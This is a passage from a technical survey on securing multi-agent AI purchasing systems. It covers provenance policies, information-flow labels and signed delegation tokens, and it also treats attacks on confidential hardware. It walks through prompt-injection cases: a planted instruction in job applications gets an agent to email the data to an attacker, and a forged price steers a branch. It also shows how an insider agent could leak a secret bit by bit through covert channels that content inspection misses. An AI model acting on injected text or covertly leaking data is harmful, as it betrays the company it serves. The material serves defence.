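### FORGE: rules about an action's history

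*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a reference monitor that is put around the agents without changing them. FORGE records every message, tool call and result from all the agents as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Before an agent acts, FORGE traces the arrows back from that action and checks the action's history against rules written in Datalog, a logic language.

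For the purchasing company, the rules might be:

```
Tainted(e) :- FromOutside(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(p) :- Payment(p), Tainted(p), not AccountConfirmed(p).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it came from outside or depends on a tainted event, however long the chain of dependencies. FORGE would then block any tainted payment unless an employee had confirmed the account. In the steel fraud, the chain runs from the forged price list through the mail reader's note and the manager agent's order to the payment.

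Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to compare two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. One, from FIDES, forbids consequential actions once untrusted text is in the context. The other, their own provenance policy, checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. In all four set-ups below, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

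| Extra defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Filter that removes unneeded tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The provenance policy was nearly as secure as the FIDES policy and allowed almost twice as many tasks. But this comparison is a little unfair to FIDES, because it leaves out the hidden variables that make the FIDES policy less restrictive.

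FORGE can also enforce rules across several agents. In another test, five agents searched a US drug-label database to assess possible links between medicines and health problems. Each needed a supervisor's approval before using the data. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised accesses in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none, still got all 15 answers right, and took 67 seconds on average instead of 59.

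The guarantee covers only the channels that developers have connected to FORGE. If an agent can open a network connection some other way, FORGE will not detect it. Companies can use a language model to translate plain-language rules into Datalog, but the model may omit or mistranslate a condition, so someone has to check the result.

### Keeping labels attached between agents

Information that one agent treats as data can become another agent's instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this boundary laundering and demonstrates it with three agents that each run CaMeL. A user asked a manager agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The manager had a database agent fetch the applications, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outside address. The manager then asked a notification agent to send the summary.

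The database agent and the manager agent followed their original plans, because their privileged models never saw the applications. But the manager agent's program inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it added a step to its plan and emailed the data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that if a parent agent calls at least one other agent as a tool, and any tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change an agent's plan, even if each agent is secure on its own. The proof assumes that users can ask for any available tool and can have its result passed to another tool or agent.

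Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and variables, which keep their labels and stay hidden from that model. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the purchasing system, the manager agent could tell the payments agent to "pay this invoice" and attach the invoice's details as a variable, still labelled as coming from an outside email.

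Averaged over five models, attacks on a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% probably understates the danger, because the benchmark's attacks were designed for single agents and did not target the boundaries between agents. All these tests ran without data policies, so they show that multi-CaMeL protects the agents' plans but not the data those plans use. A forged account number could still pass through the variables into a payment unless a policy stopped it.

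On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by only a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 points and a further 0.85, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

A summary should inherit the labels of everything the model read to write it, because rewording a forged document doesn't make it trustworthy. Shared memory has to store each note's label along with its text. Otherwise, a false bank record that the mail reader saves on day 1 will look like an ordinary internal note to the manager agent on day 40. *SPA* (2026) extends information-flow control to an agent that keeps results for later requests, and can reject a new plan before it runs.

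An employee who confirms a supplier's details can upgrade the record to trusted. No agent should be able to do this on its own, or an attacker could use one agent to mark untrusted data as trusted for the others. Labels from another company's agents are only claims, even if those agents sign them.

### Learned firewalls between companies

An agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent has to act on what the other agent writes, so it cannot plan every step in advance. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) restrict what each side can send in such a conversation.

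One firewall converts incoming messages into a fixed form. For a steel purchase, the form might have fields for price, quantity and delivery date, but none for urgent appeals or instructions. A language model fills in the form, then ordinary software checks each value and deletes anything the form does not allow. Names, which could contain hidden instructions, become placeholders such as "supplier_1". The other firewall makes private data less precise before the company's agent receives it, for example by replacing an exact budget with a range. A language model learns the rules for both firewalls from example conversations.

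Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the firewalls against 864 attacks in travel planning, property and insurance. With GPT-5 as the model, attempts to extract private data succeeded 10% of the time, down from 84%, and attempts to manipulate the agent succeeded 3% of the time, down from 60%. The agents usually completed their tasks at least as well as before.

These percentages describe a fixed set of attacks and do not guarantee the same results against new ones. The software check guarantees that a supplier's agent cannot send free text to the company's agent. No such check covers the firewall that blurs private data, because it relies on a language model to apply learned rules. In some of the remaining leaks, a rule allowed a field, such as recent insurance claims, that contained more detail than the task needed.

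False information can also pass the check if it is in the right format. A supplier's agent can quote a price it doesn't intend to honour, or recommend a product the buyer doesn't need. Such recommendations and similar attempts to override the user's preferences made up about three-quarters of the remaining manipulation failures. Abdelnabi and colleagues also assume that the user's stored data is trustworthy, so their defence would not protect against a false record in the purchasing company's shared memory.

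### Where labels stop helping

Some tasks give untrusted data control of the plan. When a user asks an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, the file's author chooses the agent's actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports reruns in which CaMeL's privileged model handled one such task by writing a loop that could call any tool named in the file. The loop followed the user's request but gave the attacker everything CaMeL was supposed to withhold. Costa and colleagues found that the correct sequence of actions depended on the data in about 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks, though the agent often needed only a yes-or-no answer from that data.

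Even a fixed plan can contain choices. If the plan is to order from whichever supplier is cheaper, a false price can determine who gets the order without adding a step to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and multi-CaMeL does not prevent it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes tighter limits on each branch, but does not settle how to check the meaning of free text inside an otherwise valid request.

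False content can do harm without any forbidden flow. An attacker who cannot make the purchasing company's agent send an email might still make it summarize an email misleadingly. The user asked for the summary and is allowed to read it, so no label rule applies. The quoted hotel review is a mild version of this. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes the same case in its tests, where the agent booked the right hotel but repeated reviews that recommended the attacker's. *The LLMbda Calculus* interprets these remaining cases as a limit on what information-flow control can do, because four independently designed systems ended up with much the same ones.

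Labels also tend to spread, because combining data keeps or increases the restrictions. An agent that works long enough in one context may end up with data that it can't act on and nobody is allowed to read. The purchasing company can slow this by starting each task in a fresh context and labelling individual fields instead of whole documents, but eventually it still has to relax some labels. Costa and colleagues mention using an injection detector to upgrade documents from untrusted to trusted, but warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee. An attacker who beats the detector would get a forged document marked as trusted.

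The usual alternative to blocking an action is to ask a person to approve it. With GPT-4o, FIDES failed to complete nearly half of the banking tasks even when nobody was attacking, and most of the failures Costa and colleagues examined were deliberate blocks. If every block became an approval request, employees would soon approve requests out of habit, and a patient attacker could wait until they did. Requests are more useful if they show where the data came from, as in "This account number is from an email received today and differs from the supplier register."

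### Covert channels

Butler Lampson described a related problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer lends private data to a program that someone else wrote and wants to be sure the program cannot pass it on. Even with files and messages blocked, the program could signal a 1 by computing heavily and a 0 by staying idle, while a cooperating program on the same machine watches how busy the processor is. Lampson called such routes covert channels because nobody intended them for communication.

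Agents have many covert channels. Explicit secrecy permits leaks through the order of tool calls, and Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network messages from their model. An insider agent that knows the steel price could send a rival supplier a harmless question if the price is above a certain figure and stay silent otherwise. Each question or silence reveals one bit. The agent could reveal any whole-euro price below €65,536 in 16 steps by halving the range each time, since 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

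Lampson proposed making the program's visible behaviour follow a pattern that the customer sets. The purchasing company could send its suppliers the same number of questions at the same times each week, whatever its contracts contain. This would waste some messages and delay urgent ones, so it makes sense only for agents that handle valuable secrets. Content inspection can also miss signals hidden in ordinary text, so the remaining defence is to limit how much agents can send and which of them can both read secrets and contact outsiders.

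A limit protects large secrets better than small ones. At 100 one-bit signals a day, an insider agent would need about 11 years to leak a 50,000-character contract at eight bits per character, though compression would shorten this. The agent could leak just the contract's price within hours.

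## Proving who is asking: identity, signatures and delegated authority

A label naming the mail reader as a note's source is useful only if no other agent can write notes in the mail reader's name. The same problem applies to every request the payment program receives. Suppose it gets a request in the payments agent's name to send €1,800 to a bolt supplier. The program should pay only if the payments agent sent the request, nobody altered it on the way, the agent was allowed to make it, and the company really owes the money.

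A digital signature shows who sent a message and whether anyone altered it, as long as the sender's private key is still secret. A signed grant of authority, usually called a token, can show whether the sender was allowed to make the request. Cryptography cannot show whether the company owes a payment, because a manager agent that accepts a forged invoice will still sign the payment request with the right key and attach a genuine token. Signatures still stop a hijacked web research agent from giving orders in the manager agent's name, and they link each false statement to the agent that made it.

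### Borrowed credentials

Many agents have no identity of their own, so they log in as a person or share an account with other software. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a physician's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a human physician and opens every record, including a video that the agent cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the physician overlooks the standard warning that the agent did not use all the records.

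An attacker can exploit the same confusion. If the payments agent logs in to the bank as the finance director, it can do anything the director can, and the bank's log will show the director's name. The company also can't cut off the agent without locking out the director. A single service account for all five agents is little better, because an investigator couldn't tell which agent sent a request.

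Programs often use static API keys, long strings that work for anyone who has them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls these keys an antipattern for agents because they don't identify the holder, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. The worm that Zhang and colleagues tested could find such keys in a machine's environment variables.

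*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. MCP now supports but does not require OAuth, the system that lets users give an app permission to read their calendar, for example.

### Keys, certificates and agent cards

The alternative is to give each agent its own private key. Other programs can then use a certificate to link the matching public key to the agent's name. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer they trust, that the key belongs to that agent until a set time. Prakash notes that Uber, Stripe and Netflix already use SPIFFE, an open standard for issuing such certificates automatically to ordinary software. Before the issuing service grants or renews a certificate, it can check evidence about the program, such as which machine it runs on. Special hardware can also prove which code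 holds the key.

If the key and its certificate last an hour, a thief who copies the key can use it for an hour at most, even if nobody notices the theft. A short lifetime helps much less against an attacker who still controls the payments agent's machine, because renewal is automatic and the attacker will receive the next certificate too.

Two agents can use mutual TLS to exchange certificates when they open an encrypted connection. But if there is a gateway between them, it ends one connection and opens another, so the payment program receives only the gateway's certificate. Kasselman and colleagues therefore also describe ways to sign each request, so that the proof of identity travels with it. Checking every request like this, wherever on the network it comes from, is part of an approach called zero trust.

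They also say that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials. The runtime keeps the key and does the signing, so an injected instruction can't make the model reveal the key. It can still make the model request something that the runtime will sign.

A2A's signed agent cards do part of this job for agents at other companies. The purchasing company still has to establish whose key signed the steel supplier's card, for instance by fetching the key from the supplier's own web domain. The signature is also not evidence that the agent has the skills listed on the card, because the supplier wrote the card. Prakash describes the identities in A2A cards as self-declared, and most of what a signed card contains still is.

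### A chain of authority for one payment

An employee has to confirm every payment above €10,000. For smaller payments, the payment program needs evidence that somebody with authority allowed the manager agent to spend the money. A chain of tokens can provide this evidence. In the morning, an employee signs a token that lets the manager agent spend up to €10,000 that day. When the invoice for the bolts arrives, the manager agent signs a second, narrower token for the payments agent.

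| | Employee's token | Manager agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Manager agent | Payments agent |
| Suppliers | Any in the company's register | The bolt supplier |
| Limit | €10,000 | €2,000 |
| Expires | At the end of the day | After ten minutes |
| Further delegation | One more agent | None |

The payments agent sends both tokens to the payment program with a request for €1,800, which it signs with its own key. The program checks the employee's signature on the first token. That token contains the manager agent's public key, which the program uses to check the second token. The second token contains the payments agent's public key, which the program uses to check the request. It then checks the limits. If Cᵢ is the set of payments that token i allows, the whole chain allows only

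C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Another token can therefore remove permissions but not add them. If the payments agent wrote a third token that raised its own limit to €5,000, the program would still refuse anything above €2,000. The manager agent can write its token without contacting the employee or a central server, so the chain also works when many small tasks need different permissions.

How much an attacker gains depends on which part of the chain they steal.

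| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Copies of both tokens, but no private key | Nothing, because the program also requires the payments agent's signature |
| Control of the payments agent | Pay the bolt supplier up to €2,000 within ten minutes |
| Control of the manager agent | Pay registered suppliers up to €10,000 that day |
| The employee's signing key | Authorise whatever the employee can authorise |
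| The ability to change the supplier register | Receive the company's payments, with every signature valid |

An attacker who controls either agent can only send money to genuine suppliers, so to steal it they would also need a supplier's help or a way to change the register. Many existing systems use bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. If this system used them, a dishonest bolt supplier could gain up to €2,000 from the copies in the first row.

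The manager agent could get around the €10,000 limit by signing ten tokens for €2,000 each, because each token would be within the limit. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that the budget in Prakash's system limits each token separately and doesn't track the total spent, so other software has to add up the spending. That software can fail if two requests arrive together and both read the old balance before either changes it. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this by reserving the money in one indivisible step, then issuing a credential that works only once.

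Companies that already use OAuth can build a similar chain through a central server. In *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), an agent exchanges the user's token for a new one that names both the user and the agent, and each further agent adds another name. This design keeps a record of the original authorisation, which Prakash says OAuth exchanges fail to do. His stronger objection is that only the server can narrow a token, so agents have to contact it whenever they delegate. Configuration is also easy to get wrong. Each token names the service it is for, and the most common mistake in the gateway design is to check for the wrong service during the exchange.

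### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in a 1988 paper about a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the name of the billing file, which the user had no right to change. The compiler overwrote the bills because the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, and the compiler had no way to indicate that it was using that permission on the user's behalf.

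An agent with permanent access to the company's bank account can be tricked into using that access for someone who has no right to it, like the compiler in the confused deputy problem. A token tied to a task works like a capability in an operating system. The payments agent has to use authority that came from the requester, so it can't make a payment for the mail-reading agent, which has no payment authority to pass on.

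The same confusion can arise inside a service made of many small programs. An attacker who finds an access token in one program's log file could use it for a new transaction with a larger amount. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which is valid only for one transaction with fixed details. They also warn against tools that forward an agent's token to other services, since more programs could then steal it or act in the agent's name.

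As with capabilities, an attacker can still try to deceive the issuer. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model may choose a token's scope, even where cryptography stops later agents from widening it. If an attacker can persuade the manager agent to issue a token for €9,000, they don't need to tamper with one for €2,000.

### What the proposals cost and assume

South and colleagues build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that many websites use for logins. In their design, one token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third, signed by the user, refers to both and sets out what the agent may do. Users can describe the limits in plain language. A model turns the description into formal rules, which ordinary software enforces once the user approves them.

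South and colleagues concede that users may miss errors in the translation and that a prompt injection could influence it. The login provider can also see which services each agent visits. The paper proposes a design but reports no speed measurements.

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested a complete system, *SAGA*. A central service, the Provider, keeps a register of users and their agents. Each agent's owner writes a policy on who may contact the agent and how often. For example, the steel supplier could allow ten contacts from purchasing agents at the company's domain.

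When the manager agent wants to contact the supplier's agent, the Provider checks this policy and gives it a one-time public key that the supplier generated earlier for its agent. The two agents then use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to agree on a secret. If the manager agent's private key is a and the private half of the one-time key is b, the public halves are gᵃ and gᵇ. Each agent combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both get gᵃᵇ, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute. The supplier's agent encrypts an access token with a key derived from this secret. The token contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the manager agent's public key. Another agent that steals the token can't use it, because its public key doesn't match the one in the token.

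Most of the delay comes from contacting the Provider. If R is the time a message takes to reach it and return, t is the time for the cryptography, and each token covers Q requests, then m requests take an extra

(R + t) × ⌈m/Q⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Syros and colleagues measured t at about 7 milliseconds. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, 100 requests would take an extra 10.7 seconds if each token covered one request, but only 1.07 seconds if each covered ten. The saving has a price, because a hijacked agent can then send up to ten requests before it has to ask the Provider again. In tests with agents on different continents and ten requests per token, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes.

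Syros and colleagues also tried eight attacks on SAGA. It blocked seven, including attempts to use another agent's token and to register unauthorised copies of an agent. In the eighth, the malicious agent had a valid token and could send requests until the token ran out, as could an attacker who had hijacked the manager agent. SAGA also assumes that nobody steals users' login details or secret keys, and that the Provider follows the rules.

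Prakash's AIP lets agents narrow tokens themselves, as in the payment for the bolts. Earlier tokens called macaroons also allowed this, but checking one requires the issuer's secret, so any service that could check a token could also forge one. AIP uses public-key signatures instead. In a test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, it added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. It also rejected all 600 attempted attacks, but Prakash was testing his own system, and a token check would still accept a hijacked agent with a valid token.

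These delays are tiny compared with the seconds a model takes to respond, so speed is a poor reason for agents to keep sharing passwords. Changing every service that has to check the new tokens is the larger job.

### Standards in late 2026

A service will make that change only if it knows which tokens to support. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is working on this question. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, mostly combines existing standards such as SPIFFE and OAuth. In March 2026, Prakash complained that the draft's authorisation section contained only a "TODO" note. The section was detailed by July, and by 9 September an IETF working group had adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft.

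Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which may still change considerably. IETF's *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), a draft from July, is one of the competing proposals. It combines six specifications, four of which its writers are also developing.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February it published a draft concept paper for public comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a 10 November talk on the feedback. For now, the purchasing company would do best to rely on the established parts, such as short-lived certificates, and expect to revise the rest.

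### Replay and downgrade attacks

A signature remains valid when someone copies it. An attacker who recorded the signed request for €1,800 could send it again, and the payment program would accept every signature as valid. To prevent such replay attacks, the sender can include a unique number and an expiry time in each request, and the program can refuse any number it has already received. Since the token lasts ten minutes, the program has to store each number only for that long. If the program runs on two servers, they have to share the list of used numbers, or an attacker could send one copy of the request to each.

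Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a user's signed authorisation to a hash of the transaction's contents, so nobody can reuse it for a different purchase. *Provable Authority* cites later work that adds a check that each authorisation is used only once, designed to work even when several requests arrive at the same time.

In a downgrade attack, the attacker gets a system to accept an older or weaker method than it could use. Some early software for JSON Web Tokens, a common token format, read the signing method from the token itself and accepted "none" as a valid choice, so an attacker could write any token and leave it unsigned. The purchasing company would have a similar weakness if its payment program still accepted the old static key after the agents had moved to signed tokens. Kasselman and colleagues allow agents to exchange their main credentials for others that older systems can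 read, so weaker methods may remain in use for years. The payment program should have a fixed list of acceptable methods and reject everything else.

### Changed tools and similar names

An MCP server describes its tools to the agent and can change the descriptions later. An employee might approve a harmless currency converter in March and never see that its June description includes an instruction to send contract text with each request. The server's certificate would be valid both times. The runtime can catch this by storing a hash of each approved description and requiring approval again when the hash changes.

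This check covers only the description, so the operator of a remote server can still change the program behind it without anyone noticing. If the company runs the tool itself, it can also store a hash of the code and block automatic updates, though security fixes will then arrive more slowly.

An attacker could also register a web domain one letter different from the steel supplier's, obtain a valid certificate for it and publish a signed agent card there. Every cryptographic check would succeed because the attacker controls that domain. The company can avoid this by keeping a list of suppliers' agents, with the exact identifier and public key of each. An employee should confirm these details by phone before adding them, and the company's agents should contact only suppliers on the list.

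Attackers have already combined the two methods. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported on an MCP package that used the name of the email service Postmark, though Postmark had not published it. The package worked normally for 15 versions before an update made it copy users' emails to an outside address.

### Slow revocation

When a company discovers that an attacker has hijacked an agent, it has to cancel the agent's tokens. But a service that checks signatures without contacting the issuer will keep accepting them until they expire.

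The service could check every token with the issuer. Cancellation would then take effect at once, but payments would stop whenever the issuer was unavailable. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that issuers can also send notices of cancelled tokens, which services must act on without undue delay. Relying on notices is faster for routine work, but a service that misses one will keep accepting the cancelled token.

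The ten-minute token for the bolts will probably expire before anyone notices a theft. The manager agent's token is more dangerous. If an attacker takes it over at nine in the morning and the company finds out at ten, the attacker could keep spending until evening unless the payment program checks whether the token has been cancelled. The company could reserve these live checks for tokens that last more than a few minutes.

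Cancelling the manager agent's token should also cancel every token that depends on it. But if two employees have separately authorised the same agent, cancelling one employee's token shouldn't stop the other's work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that removes individual links in a delegation chain and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain is valid. A persistent attacker could exploit this by arranging a second authorisation in advance. After an intrusion, the company therefore has to review every remaining chain, including those that look unrelated.

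### Theft of the issuer's key

For a persistent attacker, the issuing service's private key is a better target than any single token. Someone who steals it can create valid credentials for any agent, on their own computer, whenever they like. The issuer's logs won't show these credentials, and replacing the agents' own keys won't stop the attacker from making more.

In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its checks let tokens signed with it open company and government mailboxes too. A US government review board concluded that Microsoft did not know how the group had obtained the key.

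An attacker who controls the issuing service while it runs can also do great damage without stealing a key. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) carried out 16 attacks on SAGA from inside its Provider. A compromised Provider could register users without checking their identity, hand out extra one-time keys, or discard an owner's request to revoke an agent while confirming to the owner that the agent had been revoked.

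Laws and colleagues then tested several defences. The strongest spreads the Provider over several machines that must agree on each decision, but it handled only about 1% as many of the most common requests as the original system. A monitoring system that compares incoming requests with changes to the database kept about 95% of the original capacity. Another monitoring system, which uses owners' test agents to send the Provider requests with known answers, kept about 85%.

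Monitoring detected every attack in a test where the Provider tampered with 30% of requests, regardless of who sent them. An APT would be more selective. If it tampered only with requests from the purchasing company's payments agent, test requests from other agents would all receive correct answers. Monitoring could still detect the tampering, as long as the attacker couldn't alter the record of incoming requests. Neither monitoring nor test requests would detect an attacker using a copied key somewhere else.

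The company can make that key harder to steal by keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but is designed never to release the key. It can also divide the key among several holders so that none can sign alone. An intruder who controls the issuing service could still have the module sign false certificates, but only until the company removed the intruder.

It also helps to limit what the issuer's key can do. In the payment for the bolts, the chain begins with an employee's signature. If the payment program accepts any certificate that links a public key to an employee, a thief with the issuer's key can certify a new key in the employee's name. If the program instead accepts only public keys on its own short list, the forged certificate is useless there. Somebody then has to update the list by hand whenever an employee joins, leaves or loses a key, which is practical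 for the few people who can approve payments but not for every agent and service in the company.

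## Protecting data and computation on untrusted machines

The payment program can check every signature correctly and still fail if a host attacker controls the machine it runs on. Sandboxes don't help, because they are designed to protect the host from the agent. The purchasing company has this problem whenever it rents a server, since the cloud provider's administrators control the host and its technicians have physical access to the hardware.

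An agent normally has to decrypt a contract before reading it, but some processors can hide the decrypted text from the host's operating system. Cryptographic protocols can compute on data without decrypting it, or let an outsider check a result without seeing all the data used to produce it, but most are far too slow for a large language model.

| Method | What it hides, and from whom | What it proves | What the guarantee depends on | Cost for a large language model |
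|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | A program's memory, from the host's software | Which code started | The processor, its firmware and its maker's keys | About 1% to 40% of throughput |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each participant's data, from the others | Nothing, in basic versions | Enough participants not colluding | Many rounds of messages per token |
| Homomorphic encryption | Data, from the computer that processes it | Nothing about whether that computer did the right calculation | The key holder's machine | Far more computation than normal |
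| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | A model's weights, from the customer | That a particular model produced an answer | The proof system and a published fingerprint of the model | Far more computation than normal |
| Commitment | A value, from everyone until its owner reveals it | That the owner hasn't changed it | A secure hash function | Almost nothing, because no model runs inside it |

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

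A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that encrypts the data a program writes to memory and stops other software, including the host's operating system, from reading it. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so a company can move an existing agent into a protected virtual machine with few changes. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE can also produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted. Without this attestation, a dishonest host could run the agent on an unprotected machine and claim otherwise.

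Suppose the manager agent has to read contracts on a rented server. The server stores the contracts encrypted on its disk, and a small key service in the company's own office holds the key.

1. Measure the code. The company prepares a software image for the agent's virtual machine and records its hash, M. When the server starts the image, the processor computes the hash of what it has actually loaded.
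2. Sign the measurement. The key service sends a random number, n. The virtual machine creates a new key pair and gives the processor n and the public key, pk. The processor then signs a report, Sign(M, n, H(pk), settings), where H is a hash function. The settings include the firmware version and whether the host may debug the virtual machine.
3. Check the report. The key service uses the chip maker's certificates to verify that the signature came from a genuine processor. It compares M with its own record, checks that n is the number it just sent, and refuses if debugging is on or the firmware is out of date.
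4. Release the key. The key service encrypts the contract key with pk. The host passes the message on but cannot decrypt it, because only the virtual machine has the matching private key.

The random number stops the host from replaying an old report, and the hash of pk stops it from substituting its own public key. But M describes only the software that started, not the emails the agent reads later or the notes in the shared memory. It covers the model's weights only if they are part of the image, or if software in the image checks their hash before loading them.

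The host can still switch the virtual machine off, delay its messages and see how much data it sends. It may also be able to follow which parts of memory a program uses. Researchers built a tool, TDXRay, that traces these patterns on Intel's TDX. In a response also titled *TDXRay*, AMD says such techniques are outside the threat model for SEV-SNP and recommends existing precautions, such as algorithms whose running time doesn't depend on secret data. Cryptographers often write code this way, but doing so would be much harder for an agent that searches a folder of contracts, because the agent uses different memory for each contract it opens.

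### Language models on confidential graphics processors

A TEE around the manager agent does little to protect contract text if the agent sends that text to a model on an unprotected machine. Large models usually run on graphics processors, so Nvidia has added a confidential mode to its recent ones. The graphics processor provides its own attestation, and the virtual machine encrypts the data passing between the two.

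Measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that Nvidia's H100 processed 4% to 8% less text in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) recorded losses of 11.5% to 20.2% when many requests ran at once. The larger of the two models in that test also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than in normal mode, so a company would need spare capacity.

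Configuration may matter more than the choice of chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential computing on Nvidia's newer B200 reduced performance by 30% to 40% with standard software settings but by only 1% to 3% after tuning. Asad and Grunseid both work at the company Confidential.ai and probably have an interest in showing that the loss is small, but they compared performance with and without confidential computing on the same physical machine.

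The graphics processor calculates as fast as usual in confidential mode. According to Asad and Grunseid, the slowdown comes from a fixed delay for each operation the host starts and from encrypting traffic between graphics processors. A large batch of requests spreads the fixed delay over more work. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200, where overhead was high for small inputs and batches and fell as they grew. Five purchasing agents with a private server would send few requests at a time, so they might lose more speed than a busy cloud service.

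Ordinary processors also have TEEs, which Chrapek and Copik found can be cheaper or more secure than those on graphics processors.

### Attacks with physical access

In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers published several cheap ways to defeat trusted execution environments (TEEs) with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. Current servers use DDR4 memory or the newer DDR5.

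| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | An interposer on DDR4 memory | Reading and changing memory protected by SGX, and breaking SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | An interposer on DDR4 memory | Stealing the key that an SGX machine uses for attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | An interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the operating system | Stealing attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
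| DDRop (2026) | $159 | One brief visit to fit an interposer on DDR5 memory, and control of the host's software | Reading protected memory and forging attestation on TDX |

The Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on it. WireTap took up to 45 minutes to extract a key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Earlier research had put the cost of an interposer set-up at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could build theirs with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

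TEE.fail works because the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. When a program computes a signature, it may look up entries in a short table, and the private key determines which ones. The attacker records the encrypted form of every entry, recognises each lookup, and works out the private key from the sequence without decrypting any memory.

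An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report on any computer, even one without a TEE. Someone who wants the purchasing company's contracts could buy a similar server and extract its key at home. If they also control the host of the company's rented server, they can copy the encrypted contracts and answer the key service with a forged report. The service would then send them the contract key without anyone physically tampering with the company's server. Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting a report from a different computer.

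Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from specific processors in places known to be secure. The purchasing company could keep a list of these processors in its key service. This would stop the attacker with a server at home, but not a technician who attacks one of the listed machines.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes what is in memory instead of just reading it. TDX can verify that memory is encrypted but not that it is current. The attackers' interposer makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it, so the old contents remain and still decrypt correctly. When TDX's firmware tries to clear a new page table, which records where a virtual machine's memory is, the attacker drops those writes so that entries they prepared in advance stay in place. The attacker's own virtual machine can then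 reach any address in the server's memory.

From there, De Meulemeester and colleagues could corrupt another virtual machine's settings, with a 50% chance per attempt of switching on debugging, then copy its memory and restore the settings. They could also give their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, so that it passed attestation while running a backdoor. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

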